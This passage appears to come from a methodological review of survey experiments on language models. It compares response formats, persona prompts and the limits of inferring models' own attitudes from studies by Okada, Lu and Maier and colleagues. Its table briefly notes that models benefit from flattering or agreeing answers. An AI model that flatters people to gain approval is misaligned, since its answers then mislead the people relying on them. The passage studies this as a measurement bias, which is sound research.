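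| Format | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Graded pairs matched for desirability | The "agree" option and most of the benefit of flattering answers | Possible side preferences, a new middle grade and little information about the overall level |
| Written answers mapped to anchors | The model's own choice of a number | A spread and an average that depend on the anchors and the formula |
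| Two options | The middle and the endpoints | Preferences for a word or letter, and an arbitrary side for neutral judgments |

In all three experiments, the models were also answering as assigned personas. Format effects can still be measured because the same persona answered in each format, and a change in its answers has to come from how the model responds to the format. The personas are a much bigger problem for measuring the models' own attitudes. Okada and colleagues' prompts described each persona's traits in plain adjectives, with qualifiers such as "very" or "a bit", and the models then rated statements about those same traits. A high correlation with the assigned profile shows that a model can apply a description consistently, but not which statement it would choose without one.

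The support rates that Lu and colleagues report have a similar limitation. They are averages over the profiles in the sample, so a model that predicted everyone's views perfectly would support abortion rights about as often as the people it imitated, whatever its default answer. Maier and colleagues came closer to measuring a default when they left out the demographic details, but the model was still playing a participant in a product survey, answering about purchases it doesn't make itself.

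Simulation may also produce middle answers because, when a prompt reveals little about a person, guessing near the average reduces the risk of large errors. But the average in the product surveys was 4, and the models mostly answered 3, so this doesn't explain their direct ratings unless they also misestimated the average.
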